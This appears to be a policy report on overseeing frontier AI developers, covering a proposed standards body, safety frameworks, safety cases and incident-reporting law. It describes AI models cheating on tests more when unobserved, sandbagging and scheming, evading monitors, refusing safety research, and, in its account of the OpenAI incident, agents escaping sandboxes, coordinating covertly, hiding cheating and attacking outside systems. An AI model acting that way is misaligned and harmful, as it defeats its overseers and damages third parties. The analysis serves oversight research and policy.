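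The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and aims to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. The government would not oversee it, and the companies have not explained what it could do to a member that disobeyed.

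In late September the three companies had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI. 李 reports that they also did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. A developer outside the body could benefit from the members' caution without being cautious itself. Compulsory membership would have prevented this.

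The government's own contribution was the accord of 29 September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which President Trump still opposes. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The plan for a supervised SRO has led to a voluntary accord and preparations for a private body. Both keep the idea of common standards but lack an agency that could overrule the industry.

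### Who sits on the board and who can remove them

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas would likewise give independent governors two or three more seats than industry on an AI board. The April version of the proposal gave every member company a seat. With a dozen companies, the board would have needed at least 14 independent governors, for a total of at least 26 members. In the July version, the companies together elect a smaller number of governors, which also makes it harder for one company to push through rules that suit only itself.

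Hassabis wants a board of eminent technical experts. Thomas would instead choose governors for good judgement and experience of adversarial oversight, because they would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff did the technical work. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it.

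The double majority should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also gives the companies a veto. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, any three of the five could keep an independent seat empty. If they did this twice, each side would have five governors. A rule that kept departing governors in office until the board agreed on successors would remove this advantage, though industry could still hold out for lenient candidates.

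The power of removal has become more important since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas reads the decision as allowing the president to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so that any agency supervising AI would follow the politics of the White House. An SRO's governors would work for a private non-profit. Thomas would let only the board remove them, and would stagger their terms and make them longer than four years so that no president could outlast them all in a single term.

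Courts might not accept this protection in full. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of job security for members of a board that oversees company auditors. Congress had created that board and the SEC appointed its members, whereas FINRA is a private corporation. But one of Thomas's suggestions is that the statute should name the first governors of an AI body, and opponents could then argue that those governors were effectively government officers. Thomas also suggests having a mixed committee choose them, which may be a little safer.

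### Paying for expertise

At Thomas's benchmark, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year. The same money would pay for 500 people on ordinary federal salaries, at $200,000 each, but few of them would be the engineers whom AI companies want to hire.

Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI computing, a round number for illustration. A levy of 0.1 per cent would pay for the 100 engineers. Doubling the budget to cover test computing, secure buildings and lawyers would raise the levy to 0.2 per cent. A budget the size of FINRA's, $1.3 billion, would need only 1.3 per cent.

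Cost is therefore a weak objection to an expert supervisor, and the form of payment matters more. If ten developers shared the engineers' cost equally through voluntary dues, each would pay $10 million, and the supervisor would lose the money for ten engineers' salaries if one developer left in anger. Under the levy, a developer that bought a fifth of all computing power would pay $20 million and could stop paying only if it stopped buying computing power. Some companies, such as Google, run their own data centres, so the levy would also have to cover the computing power that a company supplies to itself.

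Thomas proposes that the statute set a minimum and a maximum rate. The minimum would stop a hostile supervising agency from underfunding the SRO, but it would not protect the SRO from a slump. If spending on computing halved, the SRO's income would too, perhaps just as struggling companies began to cut back on safety.

Nguyen and colleagues consider industry money more dangerous than this. They draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe and tested. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while public-interest institutions carried out the evaluations. This separation is attractive, but it depends on funding that philanthropists or Congress could withdraw. A compulsory levy is a reasonable compromise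 if no company can direct how the supervisor spends it.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment with environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides evidence that how auditors are paid affects their honesty. The state required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment.

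The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

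Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports became more truthful only where the new one applied, which suggests that incentives mattered more than skill or character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

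The main comparison tests all the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from how auditors were assigned and how much from the repeat visits or the bonus for accuracy. Pollution readings are also physical quantities that a second engineer can check. A supervisor could repeat some tests of AI models in the same way, but it could not directly check whether a model would stay under human control. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, and few evaluators can test a frontier model.

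Gujarat's old system closely resembles the arrangement in which an AI company chooses and pays its outside evaluator. Licensed private bodies would reproduce part of the problem, because a developer could choose among them. An SRO funded by a compulsory levy would avoid the problem, as long as the companies that elect some of its governors did not also choose their own examiners.

### What delegated checking missed at Boeing

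A supervisor can lose its independence even when the law is clear about who is in charge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to do every check on a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

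The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing expanded the conditions in which MCAS would operate and made it more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the expansion. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later published the results of Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

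The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. In this case, the FAA lost track of a design change after assessing the risk. AI developers change their models constantly, so a supervisor that relied on the developers' employees could lose track in the same way.

Thomas's design delegates some work to safety officers named by each developer. They might need a licence from the SRO to sign off evaluations, and they would sit on a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. A licence would give them a professional reputation to protect and a credential they could take to another job, but their employer would still decide their pay and promotion. Congress tried to address that problem at Boeing with a December 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and penalises managers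 who interfere with their work. An AI law could copy both rules.

### Guarding secrets

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its findings could also help attackers, for example if a report explained how to make a model plan a cyberattack. FINRA offers little guidance on these risks because its inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset.

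Nguyen and colleagues would sort findings into three levels from the start. The public would see general ratings, the company would receive confidential findings about its own model, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group in the intelligence agencies could advise on which threats to test for but would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues expect that without such limits, officials would classify more and more until the body in effect worked for the intelligence agencies.

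Engineers on loan from a developer could bring useful knowledge to the SRO, but they could also take rivals' secrets back to their employer. In Thomas's plan, they would help draft rules while permanent staff carried out examinations. This lowers the risk if the SRO also keeps the two groups' files and computer systems separate. Requiring security clearance would shrink the pool of possible staff, because many leading AI researchers working in America are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get it.

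Even the most secure supervisor learns little if developers can refuse it access. Developers now give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit to several years of funding and access in a single agreement, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

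### Capture and entrenchment

A supervisor can drift towards the industry's view even without taking bribes. It depends on companies for information, its staff may hope to work for them, and its governors may develop interests that align with the industry's. Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance, in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

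The history of FINRA's predecessor gives some support to that view. In 1994 economists found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the industry's own regulator, had not stopped the practice. The SEC then required it to have a more diverse governing board, with seats for the public. Thomas cites the episode as evidence that an SRO can be reformed. He adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would bring some of that influence into a public process.

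That reply depends on an agency willing to overrule the SRO. A dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, but each would have far more political influence than a typical broker. Objections from a few technology executives stalled the draft order in August, so the agency might give in too. Independent governors and a compulsory levy would help, but they would not protect the agency from the same pressure.

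Established companies might also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas replies that compliance costs little compared with frontier-scale computing, but it could still burden competitors with smaller budgets. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, they would take 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion training budget, but a quarter of the budget of a small company that distils a capable model for $20 million. The SRO could charge small developers less, or the levy could pay for their tests. Public comment before a rule takes effect would also let newcomers and their investors object, though this would help only if the supervising agency listened.

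### Mission creep and political misuse

Supervisors may extend their work from catastrophic risks to any complaint about AI. Thomas would confine the SRO to dangers such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, leaving out copyright and job losses. Nguyen and colleagues want some of these wider harms included, arguing that the public will not trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A broader mandate might win that trust, but it would also give officials more reasons to intervene. The case for powerful and secretive supervision is much stronger for catastrophic risks than for these other harms, which existing agencies could handle.

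ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* also proposes a time limit, under which its federal regulator would close after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force legislators to reconsider the mandate, but a divided Congress could end supervision by failing to vote.

Political misuse is the objection that recent events support most clearly. A president who controlled the supervisor could delay a critic's model or clear a friend's, and justify either decision on safety grounds. Influence can also work in the other direction. In May 2026 the White House called off an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the signing, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the president that morning, according to Lawfare.

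Thomas proposes giving day-to-day decisions to a board that the president cannot dismiss and requiring the supervising agency to give reasons that a court can review. ARI's plan would let the government act in an emergency, subject to prompt judicial review. These protections are worth having, but they work slowly compared with the AI market. If a judge takes two months to overturn an unjustified 30-day delay, the company will already have waited the full 30 days.

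## Setting the safety standard a developer must meet

A supervisor needs a standard to judge a developer against. Lawmakers can write detailed rules, such as a list of tests that every model must pass. They can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and let officials or courts decide what that duty requires in a particular case. Or they can require each developer to write its own standard and follow it.

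Detailed rules are the easiest to enforce, but they become outdated quickly, and there is no agreed measure of a model's safety to base them on. A developer could also pass every required test and still overlook a danger that the tests don't cover.

A broad duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state could bring this case without a specific rule about test environments. But a court will decide what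 OpenAI owed the public only long after the attack, and until then other developers must guess what the duty requires of them.

A developer that writes its own safety standard can draw on what it knows about its models and update the standard quickly, but it has an incentive to choose one it already meets. American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on self-written standards.

### What a safety framework contains

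A developer usually sets out its standard in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The previous version also covered persuasion, so a supervisor should ask why a developer has dropped a risk as well as which risks remain.

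For each risk, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it can repeat easily, and then uses slower methods such as expert review where it needs more detail.

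A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users and protecting its weights from theft. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's growth, decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

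### How a safety case works

A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one use. It consists of the claim that the system is safe enough for that use, an argument for the claim and evidence supporting the argument. A good safety case also describes what would invalidate it.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how this could work for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer might argue that its model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming because it is incapable of scheming. As evidence, it could show that the model fails tests of skills that scheming requires, such as working out when people are watching it. The argument would not hold if the model had failed those tests on purpose, or if the testers had given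 it too little time or poor tools. Further training could also give the model the missing skills.

A developer could instead argue that a scheming model would be too weak to do serious harm, or that its controls would stop the model if it tried. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind these arguments still needed research. The first argument has since become harder to make because models have improved so much. Developers now depend more on showing that a model has no tendency to scheme and that they would catch it if it did.

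A safety case is more useful to an official than a general assurance because it lays out specific steps in an argument that the official can challenge. The official should start by looking for anything that would defeat the case, since a developer can always add more evidence for a claim without addressing its weakest assumption.

### Checking four claims about subversion

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, has set out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to develop frontier AI. They appear in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) and concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control it or its successors:

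- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment, the developer's use of the model for its own work.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

**Training did not reward subversion.** Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three sources of evidence. Assessors can test checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They can inspect the training data, including the tasks the model attempted and the rewards it received. They can also review a log of what the developer changed whenever something looked wrong.

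The claim would gain support if the checkpoints showed no rise in power-seeking and a large sample of rewarded attempts contained no subversion. It would fail if training had rewarded the model for pretending to obey to protect its own goals. Tests of the finished model could miss this tendency because it might appear halfway through training and then become hidden.

The log matters because a developer may respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Doing this often enough may teach the model to hide such reasoning. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable. Apollo also plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard.

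**Tests suggest no propensity for subversion.** The UK AI Security Institute tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two models frequently refused to engage with it. Even open refusals could hold back safety research if many copies of a model refused. A supervisor should therefore decide whether refusals count before seeing the results.

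A model that attempts subversion in none of *n* independent runs could still have a true rate of attempts as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 runs without an attempt, the upper limit is about 0.3 per cent, so a company that gave the model a million tasks could face up to about 3,000 attempts.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by mentioning that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same mention barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and measured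 cheating on one task, not subversion, but a supervisor could ask for the same comparison in tests for subversion. A confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim, and a large gap between the two rates would remove much of the support it gets from tests that found no subversion.

Comparisons with earlier models are limited evidence that a new model is safe. In July, Apollo's *Scheming research* page reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This finding does not establish that Sol has no propensity for subversion, because the earlier models might have had one too.

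**The model never attempted subversion in internal use.** A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim. To support it, a developer needs complete records and a search that rarely misses anything. Anthropic's experience suggests this is hard. In July 2026 the company reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and found no other incidents as severe.

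All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation, so the incidents are not clear cases of subversion. But they suggest that a company can search in good faith and still miss what it is looking for. A supervisor could estimate how much a search misses by planting 200 invented examples of subversion in the records. If the search found 180 of them, it would probably miss about one in ten similar real cases.

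The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to reconcile with these claims. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If the company classed that work as internal use, it could not claim that subversion never occurred in internal use, and if it classed the work as testing, it could not claim that tests had found no propensity for subversion. A supervisor should not let a developer avoid both conclusions by reclassifying the work.

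**The developer would detect subversive reasoning.** Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Evidence for the claim would include a monitor that catches most planted examples of subversive reasoning, and tests showing that the model cannot plan anything complicated without writing out its reasoning. The claim would fail if a model subverted a control while its written reasoning looked innocent. The UK AI Security Institute warned on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

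A supervisor with little time should check this claim first, because the evidence for the other three depends partly on it. Assessors read a model's reasoning to interpret training records, tests and internal transcripts. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it both chooses well when to misbehave and reasons in ways people do not understand. If developers can no longer follow that reasoning, clean results on the other three claims are less reassuring.

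### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made safety frameworks a legal obligation since January 2026. Under the law that the California Legislature passed, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

- draws on recognised national, international and industry standards
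- sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and tests whether models reach them
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights and responds to safety incidents
- manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight
- makes sure its staff carry all this out, and decides when to update the framework.

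The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes gradual harms, however large.

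A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The law also covers incident reports, whistleblowers and fines.

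SB 53 is a narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the new law left out some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who based *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle of "trust but verify".

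The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* sets out the reasoning. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while lawmakers wait for better evidence. The state therefore trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check what the companies claim, and the evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later.

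As enacted, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law dropped this requirement, along with a provision letting the attorney general make rules. Late amendments also removed a requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally, according to another California Legislature analysis. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

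California has since begun to fill this gap. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. In November his office went further in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent checks during training, development and deployment. These are still recommendations, so for now SB 53 lets developers set most of the standard themselves.

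### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union also lets developers write much of their own standard, but it gives them more instructions. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

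| | California SB 53 | EU Code's safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Compulsory for large frontier developers | Voluntary way to comply with compulsory duties |
| **Risks** | Catastrophic harm from a single incident | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus others the provider identifies |
| **Thresholds** | The developer describes how it sets them | The provider sets measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached |
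| **Outside evaluation** | The developer describes how it uses assessors | Generally required, with exceptions |
| **Unacceptable risk** | The developer follows its own framework | The provider commits not to proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| **Main reader** | The public | The European Commission's AI Office |

Signatories to the Code commit to writing a framework that covers their general approach and a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. This comes close to requiring a safety case. As Alan Chan notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, which gives officials something to compare with its actual behaviour.

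The Code is more demanding than SB 53 on paper, particularly because providers must use measurable tiers and send detailed reports to a regulator. Those reports give European officials more information to challenge a weak framework. But the provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. It is also harder for outsiders to notice a weak framework than under SB 53, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary.

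### How a standard can fail

A threshold may be so vague that it never applies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without the model and 18 per cent with it. The framework does not specify whether an 8-percentage-point increase is enough, so the company can decide after it has seen the result. A supervisor could require the company to set the figure before testing and explain any later change.

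Developers may also loosen a framework when competitors advance. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development if it both led the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep it from meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

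Anthropic's decision has a reasonable case behind it. A company that pauses alone may do little to slow its rivals, and an honest, modest promise may be better than a bold one that the company would break. But the change removed the commitment just as competition made it harder to keep. SB 53 would not have prevented this, since it only requires a developer to publish and justify the new version. A minimum standard set by the state would bind competitors too.

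Finally, a company may comply only on paper. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed serious design flaws that they should have found with more care.

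In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's Attorney General similarly alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, a supervisor would have learned very little from OpenAI's published policies about how the company ran its tests.

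### Whether self-written standards are worthless

These failures support the objection that a standard is worthless if the company writes it. Legal enforcement could even make the problem worse. If a supervisor checked only whether each company followed its own framework, the companies that promised the least would find it easiest to comply.

These standards still produce evidence for later rules. Once several developers have published frameworks, officials can compare them. If one company already tests its models every month during training, another will find it harder to argue that such tests are impractical. If every company uses a different measure of biological risk, lawmakers learn that they should fund research on measurement before writing a threshold into law. Lawmakers also get a better idea of which rules need outside enforcement when a company repeatedly misses its own targets.

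California offers some support for this reply. About a year after SB 53 passed, the governor's office was recommending standards set by the state. But the governor's announcement mainly cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, rather than anything officials learned from published frameworks. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 also emerged from an investigation. Self-written standards can therefore help lawmakers, but the most useful evidence may come from checking them.

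Lawmakers can make that evidence easier to use by requiring developers to answer the same questions in the same format, report tests that went badly, and keep earlier versions of their frameworks available. They could also set a date for deciding which common practices should become compulsory, so that temporary reliance on companies' own standards does not become permanent by default.

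## Getting reports of incidents and warnings from staff

A safety framework describes what a developer plans to do. To learn what has happened, a supervisor relies on scheduled reports, compulsory incident notices, requests for documents and employees who speak up.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries can show a trend, but they contain only what the company has noticed and chosen to assess. Incident notices arrive sooner, once someone decides that an event qualifies. Document requests can reveal what the company overlooked or left out, though officials need some idea of what to ask for. Employees may know about a problem before it appears in any of these sources, but they may lose their jobs if they report it.

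### The OpenAI incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and other companies. In September, the UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, examined the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel found that no human had directed the individual steps, and that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

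Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that OpenAI had not intended for messages. Other agents began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not recognise their significance.

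On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 4 July the agents' activity had taken the service down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

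Agents that were stuck on difficult tests then started looking for answers in other companies' systems. On 9 July, one took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On 11 July, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

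Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and that it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and by the next day OpenAI's investigators had linked the company's own agents to the breach. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made a public statement on 21 July.

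OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July. It later locked away the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

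OpenAI already had a monitoring system that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Most of what the public knows about who understood what, and when, comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated separately but focused on the models' behaviour. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit and several inquiries, so it has an interest in showing that its staff missed the early signs rather than ignored them.

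### What other searches found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, where it found its first three incidents. Anthropic announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). GovTech reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations whose systems its models had entered had noticed at the time. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

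The cause, unlike at OpenAI, was that somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, but this made no difference to the organisations whose systems they entered.

More of OpenAI's activity emerged over the following weeks. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), describes more than 18,000 messages that agents posted on a German programming site and reports that the EU is investigating. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models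 engaged with US government websites*). Transluce had found some of its evidence on the open web, so a supervisor should take reports from outsiders too. SB 53 requires California to provide a way for the public to submit them.

### What the laws count as an incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
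- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

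New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature first passed counted the 72 hours from when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the final agreement instead described 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. A developer can form a reasonable belief well before it makes a determination, especially if it doesn't try to make one quickly.

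The EU's Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board would bring incident reporting to the federal level. The board would also have access to models before release.

### Applying the deadlines to OpenAI

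The table assumes that the events at OpenAI were reportable and that New York's law was already in force. It takes 31 May as the latest possible date for the late-May sighting.

| What starts the clock | Due in New York (72 hours) | Due in California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff see the behaviour**, by 31 May | 3 June | 15 June |
| **Monitoring tool raises an alert**, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
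| **OpenAI opens a security incident**, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| **OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face**, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

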